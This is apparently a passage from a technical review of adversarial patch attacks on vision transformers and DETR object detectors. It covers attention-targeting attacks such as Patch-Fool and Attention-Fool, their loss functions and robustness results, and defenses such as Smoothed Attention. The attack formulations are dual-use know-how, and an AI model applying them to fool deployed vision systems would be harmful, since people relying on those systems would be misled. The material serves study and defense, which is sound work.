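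The projection matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn a token into its query and key. The largest singular value of the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ is the largest factor by which the product can stretch a vector, so it limits how fast a logit can change as the token changes. In the first layer, this value is 0.80 in a randomly initialized model, 60.96 in a trained ViT-B and 175.28 in DeiT-B, which has the same design but a different training recipe. It shrinks with depth in the trained models, reaching 4.83 in ViT-B and 28.72 in DeiT-B by the sixth layer, compared with 1.21 at random initialization.

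Small changes to a token can therefore shift its first-layer logits far more in a trained model than in an untrained one. The shift can be up to 76 times larger in ViT-B and 219 times larger in DeiT-B if the changes and the queries both align with the most strongly stretched direction, though they may not. A high singular value allows attention to concentrate but doesn't force it to. *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) formalizes this with a lower bound on the entropy of the attention weights (a measure of how evenly they are spread) that depends on this same singular value. A higher value also doesn't mean that a model is more vulnerable, since DeiT-B resisted patches better than ViT-B in the experiments of Lovisotto and colleagues.

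Training seems to produce these large values because concentrated attention is useful. Govindarajan and colleagues explain that when a token carries information that reduces the training error, its key vector grows longer, and so does the query vector of the token that collects the information. Each vector's update depends on the other vector, so growth in one can speed up growth in the other.

Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, observed a related development in 36 small language models. During training, the queries spread over more dimensions while the keys usually contracted into fewer, and attention became more peaked as the keys contracted. Forcing the keys to contract further sharpened attention, and repeatedly resetting the spread of the key matrix to its initial state softened it, which suggests that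 the contraction helps cause the peaks. These results are weak evidence about ViTs because the models had only 4 to 8 million parameters and read text one character at a time, and the trend did not hold in every larger language model they examined.

Attacks may be easier when a ViT concentrates its attention on a few patches. *PatchGuard* (2025), which presents a method for detecting anomalies in images, gives a mathematical argument for this. It also compares brain scans sorted into five groups by how widely a ViT's last layer spread its attention. Attacks did less damage in the groups with wider attention. But the groups contain different images, and images with wider attention may also be easier to classify for other reasons.

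### Why the gradient mostly follows the values

A model can be open to this kind of capture without an ordinary attack exploiting it. The usual attack computes the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the patch's pixels, and this gradient has to pass back through every attention layer. For one head, the output is $A(X)\,X\,W_V$, where *X* holds the tokens and *A*(*X*) the attention weights. The weights depend on *X* too, so the product rule gives two terms, which Lovisotto and colleagues write as

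$$\nabla_X\big[A(X)\,X\,W_V\big]=\big[(\nabla_X A(X))\,X+A(X)\,1_X\big]W_V,$$

with $1_X$ a matrix of ones. The first term is the path through the attention weights, with the values fixed. The second is the path through the values, with the weights fixed.

The size of the first term relative to the second was measured on 100 ordinary ImageNet photographs, using the median over tokens and heads. ViT-T and ViT-S are the tiny and small versions of the model.

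| Layer | ViT-T | ViT-S | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.079 | 0.042 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| 6 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| 9 | 0.171 | 0.087 | 0.064 | 0.049 |
| 12 | 0.442 | 0.469 | 0.249 | 0.104 |

In most layers, the gradient through the attention weights is about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Its relative size grows much larger in the last few layers, reaching a quarter in the last layer of ViT-B. But to reach the pixels, the gradient must still pass through all the earlier layers, where it mostly flows through the values.

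The attack's update rule may make this imbalance worse. Lovisotto and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which in its basic form uses the gradient only to choose the direction in which to move each pixel, and moves it by a fixed amount. If one path's gradient is 20 times larger than the other's, it nearly always determines that direction. Because this favors the values, the attack may make little use of the attention weights. Across the models they tested, smaller ratios tended to go with less effective patches. This fits the explanation, but the models also differ in their training.

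Lovisotto and colleagues attribute the problem to the softmax, which responds very little to changes in its logits when it is saturated. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which one weight is close to 1 and the other weights and all the derivatives are close to 0. The derivative of a token's weight *a* with respect to its own logit is *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.005 when attention is spread evenly across the tokens, 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 and 0.01 at 0.99. An attacker who tries to increase the weight itself therefore starts with a very small gradient. The logit avoids this problem because its derivative with respect to the key is the query divided by 8, whatever the current weight.

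Saturation probably doesn't fully explain the ratio. The previous section's formula for small changes multiplies both paths by *a*, so a tiny weight weakens them equally. Only a weight close to 1 suppresses the path through the weights more than the other path, and few tokens have a weight that large. The path through the weights also shrinks when a token's value is close to the mean of the others, which may be common in ordinary images.

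### Why attention can still change in the finished patch

A finished patch can still change attention, because the softmax curve is far from straight. If the slope stayed at 0.005, its value when attention is evenly shared, raising the logit by 9.87 would bring the weight to about 5.5%. It actually brings the weight to 99%.

The ratios also come from unpatched images. As a patch gains attention, its token moves onto the steep part of the curve, where the same change in logit shifts the weight up to 50 times as much as it did at the start. Half of the measured ratios are also larger than the median, and a few heads with a strong path through the weights could be enough to start the process.

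The key can also change without any gradient through the attention weights. A token's key and value are computed from the same vector, so every step that makes the value more harmful also changes the key. That step could move the key toward the queries or away from them. If the key moves toward them, the token's attention weight rises, and the next change to its value has a larger effect on the output. An attack may therefore end up with high attention even though little of its gradient came through the attention weights.

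In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) optimized patches on the classification loss alone, with no term that rewarded drawing attention. Attention rollout on the attacked DeiT models still showed attention shifting to the patch. The optimization ran for 10,000 steps of 2/255 each. About 128 such steps can take a pixel from black to white, so the patches could end up very far from where they started. Rollout can't show which heads the patch captured or whether the model would have classified the image correctly without the shift.

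## Attacks designed to raise attention, and what they show

When a patch draws attention and also causes an error, it isn't clear whether the attention contributed to the error. If it did, an attack that rewards attention should cause more errors than one that doesn't. Two 2022 attacks on ViTs, Patch-Fool (Fu et al.) and Attention-Fool (Lovisotto et al.), add an attention term to the classification loss. Both papers also report results without that term, which allows the comparison.

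### Weights or logits

Patch-Fool rewards attention weights. If the patch covers token *m*, the attack maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\alpha\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}A^{(l,h)}_{im},$$

where *l* runs over layers, *h* over heads and *i* over receiving tokens. The triple sum is the token's column sum, added up over all layers, and α is 0.002.

Even with that small factor, the attention term could easily outweigh the classification loss, because the sum can get very large. In DeiT-B, an even split of attention gives a token a total of 144 over the twelve layers, so the term starts near 0.3. If every token in every head attended only to the patch, the total would be 28,368 and the term would be 57. The classification loss reaches 57 only when the model gives the correct class a probability of about 10⁻²⁵.

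Changing pixels to draw more attention doesn't always raise the classification loss, so at each step Fu and colleagues compare the gradient of each layer's attention term with the gradient of that loss. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the attention gradient that points against the classification gradient. For example, if the classification gradient is (1, 0) and the attention gradient is (−3, 2), a step along their sum, (−2, 2), would lower the classification loss. Removing the conflicting part leaves an attention gradient of (0, 2), and a step along the new sum, (1, 2), raises the loss.

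Attention-Fool rewards logits instead, which avoids the weak gradients of the softmax. It maximizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\log\sum_{l}\sum_{h}\exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\bar s^{(l,h)}_{im}\Big),$$

where *n* is the number of receiving tokens and $\bar s$ is a logit computed from rescaled vectors. The rescaling divides each head's queries and keys by their average length, so that heads with long vectors don't dominate. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth version of the maximum, which favors the heads with the highest scores but still rewards the others. A second version of the term counts only the class token's query instead of averaging over all of them.

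### Does the extra term cause more errors?

Lovisotto and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with one 16×16-pixel patch in the top left corner, optimized for 250 steps. They reported robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Without a patch, accuracy was 85.0% for ViT-B, 86.4% for ViT-B-384 and 82.0% for both DeiT models. The models marked 384 take 384×384-pixel images, so the patch covers 0.17% of each image.

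| Robust accuracy in 2022 (%) | Classification loss alone | With attention from all tokens | With attention from the class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 13.5 | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| ViT-B-384 | 31.2 | 18.0 | 13.0 |
| DeiT-B | 36.0 | 35.5 | 33.7 |
| DeiT-B-384 | 58.8 | 55.1 | 57.2 |
| ViT-B, momentum | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B-384, momentum | 13.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-B, momentum | 16.8 | 19.3 | 13.1 |
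| DeiT-B-384, momentum | 41.7 | 39.8 | 40.6 |

In most rows the attention terms cause more errors, and on the two ViT models the effect is large. The attacks in the lower half of the table use momentum, which means that each step follows a running average of recent gradients instead of the latest one. Momentum has nothing to do with attention, yet on ViT-B it helps the attack almost as much as the class-token term does, and on DeiT-B it helps far more. Rewarding attention may therefore help partly by making up for a weak optimizer. That isn't the whole benefit, because on ViT-B-384 the class-token term still cuts robust accuracy from 13.2% to 1.9% once the attack uses momentum.

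On DeiT-B with momentum, rewarding attention from all tokens made the attack weaker. The difference of 2.5 points is only 25 images and could be chance, but the attack also weakened when the patch was in the center of the image. There, the all-token term raised DeiT-B's robust accuracy from 20.9% to 28.5%, while the class-token term lowered it to 11.7%. Most of the 197 tokens affect the prediction only indirectly, so the all-token term may mostly reward attention from tokens that matter little.

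The attention term also helped less when the attacker wanted a specific wrong answer. With a fixed target class and no momentum, classification loss alone succeeded on 30.0% of the images for ViT-B, and adding the class-token term reduced this to 19.5%. With momentum, the term made almost no difference (42.7% and 43.6%). Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that targeted attacks need a different balance between the two terms, and they warn that the single class they chose may be unusual. A real difference would also be plausible, because drawing attention away from the image's content can be enough to make the model miss the right answer, while producing a chosen wrong answer also requires a value vector that points toward it.

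Smaller patches are less effective even when the patch stays within one token's square of the image. With momentum and the class-token term, ViT-B's robust accuracy was 0.1% against a 16×16 patch, 6.3% against a 12×12 patch and 50.1% against an 8×8 patch. In each case one attacked token competes in the same softmax, but an attacker with an 8×8 patch controls only a quarter of that token's pixels and can't change its key and value as freely.

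### Layers, heads and a version that failed

Attention-Fool normally rewards attention in every layer. When Lovisotto and colleagues rewarded it in only one layer at a time, using momentum and attention from all tokens, the results depended strongly on the layer.

| Rewarded layer | ViT-B robust accuracy (%) | DeiT-B robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 16.8 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 56.1 |
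| 4 | 17.2 | 22.1 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 18.4 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 25.4 |
| All | 0.1 | 19.3 |

On ViT-B, the attention reward helped the attack when applied to the first layer or any of the last four, but made it much less effective in layers 2 to 7. On DeiT-B, applying the reward to a single layer never did better than using classification loss alone. Lovisotto and colleagues found no pattern across models that an attacker could use to choose a layer. They also report successful attacks on DeiT-B in which the last layer's attention map changed only slightly, so a defender who checks only that layer can miss a working patch.

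Concentrating the reward on one head also weakens the attack. Replacing the smooth maximum with an ordinary one, so that only the highest-scoring head in the highest-scoring layer counted, raised ViT-B's robust accuracy to 45.5%. A plain average over heads and layers gave 0.1%, as low as with the smooth maximum. This fits the earlier calculation in which several heads contribute to the effect.

The worst failure came from not rescaling the queries and keys. Without momentum, the all-token attack then left ViT-B with 81.7% accuracy, close to its clean accuracy of 85.0% and far above the 13.5% under the attack using classification loss alone. Lovisotto and colleagues think the scores of different heads were no longer comparable without rescaling. Heads with large logits would then account for nearly all of the attention term, which could also outweigh the classification loss.

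Lovisotto and colleagues report only accuracies for this version, not how much attention the patches received, so the result doesn't prove that a patch can receive a lot of attention and do no harm. The patches may have drawn attention in a head that hardly affects the prediction, or the optimization may have failed to raise attention much. Only the first case would count against the idea that high attention is enough for an attack to succeed.

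### What Patch-Fool's comparisons isolate

Fu and colleagues tested Patch-Fool on 2,500 ImageNet images in 2022, comparing DeiT models with ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. The attacker can choose which square to replace. For a DeiT, the attacker picks the square whose token has the largest attention column sum in the fifth layer when the model processes the clean image. ResNets have no attention, so the attacker uses saliency, the average size of the loss gradient over a square's pixels.

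To study the choice of square by itself, they ran the attack with classification loss alone:

| Model | Random square (%) | Square chosen by attention or saliency (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 5.21 | 4.01 |
| DeiT-S | 7.41 | 6.25 |
| DeiT-B | 24.76 | 22.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 20.43 | 12.66 |
| ResNet-50 | 31.57 | 24.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 32.09 | 22.64 |

Fu and colleagues emphasize that ViTs are less robust to these patches than ResNets of similar size. They report that under the full attack, DeiT-S has a robust accuracy 16.31 points below ResNet-50's. The table shows a gap of 17.75 points without the attention term, so rewarding attention can't be its cause. The gap also almost disappears between the largest models when the attacker makes a good choice of which square to perturb.

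Location explains some of the rest, because choosing the square well helps an attack much more against a ResNet than against a DeiT. Lovisotto and colleagues saw the same contrast when they moved their patch from the corner to the center. In attacks that used momentum and only the classification loss, the move lowered ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 49.0% to 31.1%, while ViT-B's stayed near 3%.

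Which of the two families is more robust also depends on how much the patch can change each pixel. When Fu and colleagues limited the change to 8/255, DeiT-S kept 66.83% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 51.16%. DeiT-S became the less robust model only when larger changes were allowed. This would be expected if the patch's key had to move a long way before the patch gained much attention, but larger changes also allow a more harmful value, so the result doesn't separate these two explanations.

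Choosing the square by attention gained only 1 to 3 points over a random choice. The choice of attention layer also made little difference, with results between 21.03% and 23.96% for the first six layers of DeiT-B. The fifth layer gave 21.03% in that comparison but 22.12% in the table above, apparently with the same settings, so differences of about a point are probably noise.

The test of the attention term itself used DeiT-B and one patch:

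| Objective | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Classification loss alone | 22.12 |
| Plain sum of classification and attention terms | 63.46 |
| Sum with the conflicting part of the attention gradient removed | 18.95 |

The plain sum is a much weaker attack than the classification loss alone. Fu and colleagues attribute this to poor convergence. The attention term helps only after they remove the part of it that opposes the classification loss (third row), which suggests why convergence is poor. What draws this model's attention evidently differs enough from what causes its errors that an attacker can pursue one at the expense of the other.

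Even the corrected gain of about 3 points depends on the rest of the attack. When Lovisotto and colleagues used Patch-Fool's loss with their own optimizer and a patch fixed in the corner, DeiT-B's accuracy fell to 52.9% and ViT-B's to 17.5%. Classification loss alone, with momentum, lowered them further, to 16.8% and 3.1%.

### A detector that attention alone can break

The clearest case in which raising attention was enough for an attack to succeed comes from DETR, a model that locates objects. A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of features, and each cell of the grid becomes a token for a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues put a patch near the top left corner of 100 images from COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with labeled objects. They optimized the patch to increase attention to one token out of at least 625, and only in the first transformer layer.

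They measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding the right objects in the right places, and left out objects mostly covered by the patch. On clean images, the R50 version of DETR, which has a smaller convolutional part, scored 53.00, and the R101 version, which has a larger one, scored 54.41.

| Model and patch | Classification loss alone | Attention alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
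| R50, 48×48 | 42.08 | 42.19 | 34.88 |
| R50, 64×64 | 34.91 | 29.52 | 21.03 |
| R101, 48×48 | 37.89 | 12.85 | 9.80 |
| R101, 64×64 | 31.76 | 2.05 | 2.07 |

Lovisotto and colleagues tested patches of three sizes on four DETR models. Patches optimized only to attract attention beat patches optimized only for classification loss in 9 of the 12 combinations. On R101, an attention-only patch covering less than 0.64% of the image made the detector miss nearly everything, and adding the classification loss did not strengthen the attack. On R50 with the smaller patch, the attention objective alone did no better than classification loss alone. Each lowered the detector's score by about 11 points, and combining them lowered it by 18.

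They then checked whether the damage came from the targeted token. A patch on the image affects several of DETR's tokens, because the convolutional part mixes neighboring regions before attention begins. They replaced the targeted token with the one from the clean image and left the rest unchanged. On R101 with the 64×64 patch, this raised the score from 2.05 to 50.71 for the attention-only attack, but only from 31.76 to 33.35 for the patch optimized on classification loss alone.

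So nearly all the harm of the attention attack passes through one token, while the other patch acts mostly through other tokens. The replacement restores both the token's key and its value, so it can't show whether the key or the value matters. Lovisotto and colleagues chose the first layer because they suspected that large activations from the convolutional part make it fragile. Large activations could easily give the token a harmful value as well as a key that draws attention. Restoring the clean value but keeping the patched key would separate the two effects.

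### Attention-directed attacks since 2022

Later work on detectors suggests that it matters which tokens attend to the patch. *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors* (2026) presents a patch that a person might carry.

 

The localized attack rewards attention to the patch only from tokens inside the person's detection box, and a second term acts on DETR's later layers. The patch is optimized on DETR and then tested on five other detection transformers. On a pedestrian dataset, a patch that only raised the detector's "background" score cut average precision by 30.11 points. Patch-Fool increased that drop by 4.65 points, and the localized attack increased it by 27.56. The term for tokens inside the box added more than 20 points on its own.

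In this study, the patch gained 4.8 times as much attention from object tokens as from background tokens, compared with 1.3 times for Patch-Fool. Attention seems to do more damage when it comes from the tokens that the output depends on, as with the class-token term on ViTs. These ratios don't measure the total attention either patch received.

In *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches*, Alam, Alouani and colleagues (2023) used two patches to attack detectors with deformable attention. One patch redirects the queries' sampling toward a second location and raises the logits there. The other patch, placed at that location, is optimized only to increase the model's loss. A token's influence depends on its attention weight and its value displacement. The first patch supplies the attention weight and the second supplies the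 value displacement, so a harmful patch doesn't have to attract attention by itself. Alam and colleagues report that average precision on COCO fell to 0 with less than 1% of the image altered.

Disrupting attention can also cause errors when no token gains attention. *Corrupting Attention* changes each pixel by at most 8/255 and uses no detection loss. It pushes the logits of object tokens in DETR's last encoder layer toward a fixed pattern. Making the logits all equal, which spreads attention evenly, cut average precision on R50 from 42.1 to 0.97. Reversing their order cut it to 1.28 and shuffling them cut it to 2.58, while random noise of the same strength only reduced it to 39.9.

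For comparison, *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (2025) describes an attack that reached 4.1 under the same limits. The "attention" in its title refers to a learned map that concentrates the perturbation on parts of the image, not the detector's own attention weights.

The 2026 experiments also support targeting logits rather than weights. The even spread reduced average precision to 0.97 when it targeted logits, but only to 7.96 when it targeted weights. However, the perturbation passes through the convolutional part of the detector, so it changes the values along with the attention. *Corrupting Attention* attributes the collapse to attention alone, but its evidence doesn't establish this because it has no test that changes attention while keeping the values intact.

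### Why these attacks can't show that attention is necessary

The DETR results are the best evidence that high attention is sufficient to cause errors, though they hold only for particular models and patch sizes. They show that optimizing a patch for attention can be enough to cause errors. This is slightly weaker than showing that attention itself is enough, because the same pixels also determine the patch's value vectors. The failures on ViTs are just as hard to interpret. If rewarding attention doesn't increase errors, that counts against sufficiency only if the patch actually received high attention, and the papers mostly don't report whether it did in the versions that failed.

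ViT-B's drop from 85.0% to 13.5% under classification loss alone confirms that a patch can be effective without an explicit reward for attention. But comparing the two objectives can't show whether a patch needs high attention to be effective, because neither objective searches for patches that receive little attention.

To find patches that fool the model without drawing high attention, an attacker would have to keep the classification loss and add a penalty on attention to the patch. A single success would refute the strict claim that effective patches must draw high attention, provided that the attacker measured attention in every layer and head. Repeated failures would be weaker evidence, because the optimizer might have missed patches that work, just as the basic attack missed many that momentum later found. *PASTA* (2026) similarly designs a backdoor trigger not to stand out in attention,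 but its attacker can also tamper with the model's training.

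## What happens to attention when attacks do not target it

An attack that rewards attention tends to produce patches with high attention, whether or not that attention helps cause errors. Patches optimized only to cause errors are better evidence of how attention relates to effectiveness, because any attention they draw is a by-product. Gu and colleagues published a detailed experimental study of such patches in 2022.

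### Corrupted squares and adversarial squares

Gu and colleagues compared DeiT models with ResNets and first tried to remove differences in training, which can greatly affect robustness. In a small test on ResNet-18, adding a second normalization technique to a model that already had one raised the success rate of patch attacks from 51.3% to 71.1%. They therefore trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with the same settings as DeiT-tiny and DeiT-small, respectively. Accuracy on clean images differed by less than 3 percentage points within each pair.

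To test natural corruption, they then picked squares of each image at random and applied one of 15 common corruptions, such as blur, at the highest severity. For the adversarial attack, they filled squares with unrestricted pixels, optimized only to lower the probability of the correct class. The fooling rate is the share of images a model misclassified afterwards, out of those that both models in the pair had originally classified correctly.

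| Fooling rate in 2022 (%) | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small | ResNet-18 | DeiT-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted squares | 3.7 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 |
| 96 corrupted squares | 18.2 | 7.4 | 31.6 | 14.6 |
| All 196 squares corrupted | 49.8 | 38.9 | 61.3 | 55.9 |
| 1 adversarial square | 30.6 | 61.5 | 39.4 | 63.3 |
| 2 adversarial squares | 59.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 95.8 |
| 4 adversarial squares | 87.2 | 100 | 96.1 | 100 |

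DeiT-small was more robust than ResNet-50 to corrupted patches, but a single adversarial patch fooled it twice as often as it fooled ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. In their rollout maps, corrupted patches on the object receive little attention and most of it stays on the rest of the object, whereas adversarial patches attract attention.

The corruption results weaken one alternative explanation for the coupling, that adversarial squares draw attention because they look strange. Heavily corrupted squares also look strange, yet they receive less attention than their surroundings. The results don't rule this explanation out, because optimized pixels can be far more extreme. They also don't show that low attention makes corrupted squares harmless. Nobody chose the content of those squares to cause an error, so they might do little damage even with high attention.

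Ignoring corrupted squares can't be the only reason for DeiT's advantage, because DeiT-small still has a lower fooling rate than ResNet-50 when all 196 squares are corrupted. Its relative advantage is larger when only 96 are corrupted, so attending to the clean squares probably helps too.

### How much the patches stood out

The rollout maps are only examples, so Gu and colleagues measured both families using the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. They calculated how much of the total gradient fell on a 16×16 patch and how often the patch contained the largest gradient value in the image.

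| Gradient measure for a 16×16 patch (%) | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total, correct class | 0.42 | 1.98 |
| Share of total, wrong class predicted | 0.55 | 2.21 |
| Largest value inside patch, correct class | 0.17 | 8.3 |
| Largest value inside patch, wrong class predicted | 0.25 | 9.63 |

If the gradient were spread evenly over the 196 squares, each would have 0.51% of it. The patch's share is close to that on ResNet-50 and about four times as large on DeiT-small, so the patch stands out more in the transformer. But about 98% of the gradient on DeiT-small lies outside the patch. A defender who blanked the square containing the largest gradient would miss the patch more than nine times out of ten.

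Gu and colleagues take these numbers as evidence that the patch attracts attention, but the numbers don't measure attention weights. The gradient measures how much any further small changes to the pixels would matter, which can differ from how much attention the finished patch receives. The maps are therefore more direct evidence than the numbers, but the study doesn't quantify them.

### Moving a finished patch

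Gu and colleagues also moved patches after optimizing them. When they shifted a patch one pixel sideways, the fooling rate was only 2.54% on DeiT-tiny and 0.27% on DeiT-small. When they shifted it 16 pixels, which lines it up with the next square, the rates were 29.15% and 8.43%. On the ResNets, the rate was below 1% for every shift they tried.

They think the patch keeps working because it can still mislead attention when it fills exactly one square. That is plausible, since the same pixels again form one token and only the position vector differs. But realignment restores the token's value as well as its key, so this test doesn't show which one matters. Much of the effect is also lost at the new location, compared with fooling rates of 63.3% and 61.5% at the original one.

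Patches worked even less well on other images, with fooling rates of 6.4% for DeiT-tiny and 2.1% for DeiT-small. A patch kept in the same position has the same first-layer key in every image, so it should capture attention in many of them if the queries share a direction across images. If so, the low fooling rates suggest that capturing attention in the first layer isn't enough to cause an error. This is a guess, because the study reports no attention measurements for transferred patches.

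The attack also weakened when the patch was placed at random from the start and could overlap several squares. On DeiT-small, the fooling rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%. Gu and colleagues suggest that an attacker who controls only some of a token's pixels has more trouble misleading attention. Partial control also limits how much the attacker can change the token's value vector.

### Smoothed Attention

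A more direct test changes the attention itself. Smoothed Attention, the defense Gu and colleagues propose, divides every attention logit by a temperature *T* greater than 1 before the softmax:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij}/T)}{\sum_m\exp(s_{im}/T)}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the logit for receiving token *i* and token *j*. Dividing by *T* brings the logits closer together and makes the weights more even. If a token's 196 alternatives all have logits of 0, raising *T* from 1 to 2 reduces that token's share of the attention from 50% to 6.7%, or from 99% to 42%.

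Gu and colleagues report that smoothing made the model more robust to adversarial patches at several temperatures and rarely reduced clean accuracy. This is the study's most useful result for understanding the coupling. Within a layer, smoothing changes the attention weights but not the values, so the improvement suggests that high attention helps cause the errors.

Smoothing is a less clean test than capping the patch's weight alone, because it acts on every token and the altered outputs change the values in all later layers. If an attacker optimized the patches for the original model rather than the smoothed one, part of the gain may come from that mismatch. An attacker who knows *T* can aim for larger logits, although layer normalization limits how large they can get.

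Gu and colleagues also argue mathematically that smoothing keeps the output closer to its clean value, assuming the patched token already has a weight close to 1. Smoothing usually helps in that case. When the patch gets little attention, smoothing can move the output further from its clean value, because it also changes the weights of the clean tokens. In the example above, a head that normally gives 90% of its attention to one useful square would give it only 18% at *T* = 2.

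### Models with local attention or none

Comparisons between architectures support the same conclusion. In the 2022 tests, Swin Transformers were about as robust to adversarial patches as convolutional networks. Swin computes attention only within local regions and shifts their boundaries between layers, so Gu and colleagues suspect that a single patch can't capture attention from the whole image. Smoothing hardly improved Swin's robustness, as would be expected if patches captured little of its attention.

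MLP-Mixer, another model in the comparison, divides images into squares like a ViT but has no attention. One adversarial square fooled its base version on 31.36% of images, about half the rate for DeiT-small. Gu and colleagues regard this as confirmation that attention makes ViTs vulnerable, but the models differ in other ways too, so the gap can't all be attributed to attention. The result also shows that a patch's content can do a lot of harm without attention, at least in a model that has other ways to mix information between squares.

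### Patches that are hard to see

The patches in those experiments were small, conspicuous blocks. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) introduced larger patches that people rarely notice. In a study with 28 participants, the average detection rate was 4.2%. The attack raises the probability of a chosen wrong class, lowers that of the correct class and penalizes visible changes, but its objective has no term for attention.

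Defenses often assume that an adversarial patch is the most salient part of an image for the classifier. Dutta and Zhang tested this with Grad-CAM, which weights a network's internal feature maps by their average gradient for a class and sums them into a heat map. They recorded whether the highest point of the map lay inside the patch, which covered 84×84 pixels, or 14% of the image.

| Model | Highest point outside the patch (%) |
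|---|---|
| VGG16 | 72.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 53.70 |
| Swin-T | 73.11 |
| Swin-B | 81.30 |

The attack made Swin-B, the largest transformer in the test, predict the chosen class for 99.4% of the images. A defense that inspects only the highest point of the Grad-CAM map would miss most of these patches.

But a point placed at random would lie outside the patch in about 86% of cases, so 81.30% is less impressive than it sounds. The attack also prefers locations that matter for the correct class according to Grad-CAM, so the highest point may often have been there before the patch was added. Without the same measurement on clean images, we cannot tell whether the patch attracted the highest point or drove it away.

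Grad-CAM also differs from attention. Its values depend on gradients and features, so a token can receive high attention weights in several heads without producing the highest point on the map. The patch has the area of about 28 ViT-B/16 input squares, so many tokens could each contribute a little. The result is therefore evidence against defenses that look for a saliency peak, but it doesn't contradict the claim that a single adversarial token needs high attention.

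The practical consequence is clearest on ResNet-50, which has no attention layers. Against a defense that uses saliency maps to find patches, the invisible patch succeeded on 89.8% of images, compared with 1.4% for the original conspicuous patch of Brown and colleagues.

### Faint changes to the whole image

An attack that spreads its changes over the whole image can fool a ViT with almost no visible change in attention. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, the faint perturbation that barely changed DeiT-S's attention maps came from PGD-20, an attack that takes 20 gradient steps on the classification loss. In their 2022 robustness tests, PGD-20 at the same strength, 0.003 per pixel, cut the model's accuracy from 79.53% to 11.40%.

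The maps are weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. They come from one example image and show only one central token's attention, averaged over the heads, so they could miss a large change in a single head or in the class token's attention. Still, they make it unlikely that the attack depends on one token capturing attention across the whole network.

Fu and colleagues also tested Swin models. At an attack strength of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 53.70% accuracy and Swin-T only 38.80%, although Swin-T was slightly more accurate on clean images. Gu and colleagues had found the opposite ranking for adversarial patches, with Swin more robust than DeiT. Differences in training may explain some of this reversal, but it is what one would expect if patches rely on global attention and faint perturbations mostly don't.

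### A proof for a simplified model

*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proves that small perturbations can change attention only a little in a simplified ViT. The paper mainly studies when adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images so that it learns to resist them, produces a model that fits its training data almost perfectly and still does well on new images. Proving this requires working out how attention changes.

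The setting is much simpler than a real ViT:

- Each image has a small, fixed number of tokens. One contains a signal that identifies the class and the others contain random noise orthogonal to it.
- The model has one attention layer and a fixed linear readout that averages over all tokens.
- Gradient descent trains only the query, key and value matrices, from small random starting values and with a small learning rate.
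- The vectors have far more dimensions than there are training images, and there are enough images for the strength of the signal.

The attacker may move each token by at most τ. If τ is no larger than a constant times the length of the signal vector divided by the logarithm of the query and key dimension, then after enough training, the largest value the attacker can give any attention weight is at most *e*/2, or about 1.36, times the smallest. A clean weight of 0.10 would therefore stay between about 0.074 and 0.136.

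The attacker can still change the output. Zhang and colleagues show that the margin (the amount by which the right answer leads) shrinks by at most an amount proportional to the product of τ, the number of changed tokens, and the length of the vector that turns a token into its contribution to the score. This limit grows as the attacker changes more tokens, even though attention hardly moves.

For somewhat larger τ, adversarial training keeps attention close to uniform, and the model behaves like a linear one. When τ reaches the length of the signal, the attacker can erase the signal itself. Every classifier then has a robust error of at least 25%, no matter how it distributes attention.

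This theory doesn't directly explain the maps from Fu and colleagues, because their DeiT-S was not adversarially trained. A real ViT also has many more layers and tokens. But the proof clarifies why a patch is different. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who can change each value by at most 0.003 can move the 768 values of one square by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.083. An unrestricted patch can move them by up to 27.7, or 333 times as far. Zhang and colleagues note that their guarantees don't cover attacks limited only in how many values they change, because even one unrestricted change can cause substantial error in the worst case.

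### Attention can also collapse without a patch

Whole-image attacks can disrupt attention. *Corrupting Attention* nearly disabled DETR by making the attention logits of object tokens equal, an attack that needs neither a patch nor a single token that captures attention. With equal logits, the head outputs the plain average of the values, so every object token receives the same mixture and the head no longer supplies information specific to each token's position.

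The disruption is most harmful in the last encoder layer. Targeting only the third of the six layers leaves DETR-R50 with an average precision of 7.36, compared with 0.97 when only the last is targeted. The method also works on deformable attention. On the DINO-Swin-L detector, making the attention weights equal cuts average precision from 56.8 to 4.73, and reversing their order cuts it to 1.44.

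An earlier attack is more relevant here because it optimized only the detection loss. Attention collapsed under it too, although part of the attention structure survived in examples where the attack failed to hide the objects. So attention can change drastically even when an attack does not target it, and the change seems to go along with success. These attacks could change each pixel by up to 8/255, about ten times the 0.003 used for the DeiT-S maps, which may account for much of the difference. The detectors also have a convolutional or other image network before the attention layers, which may amplify the perturbation.

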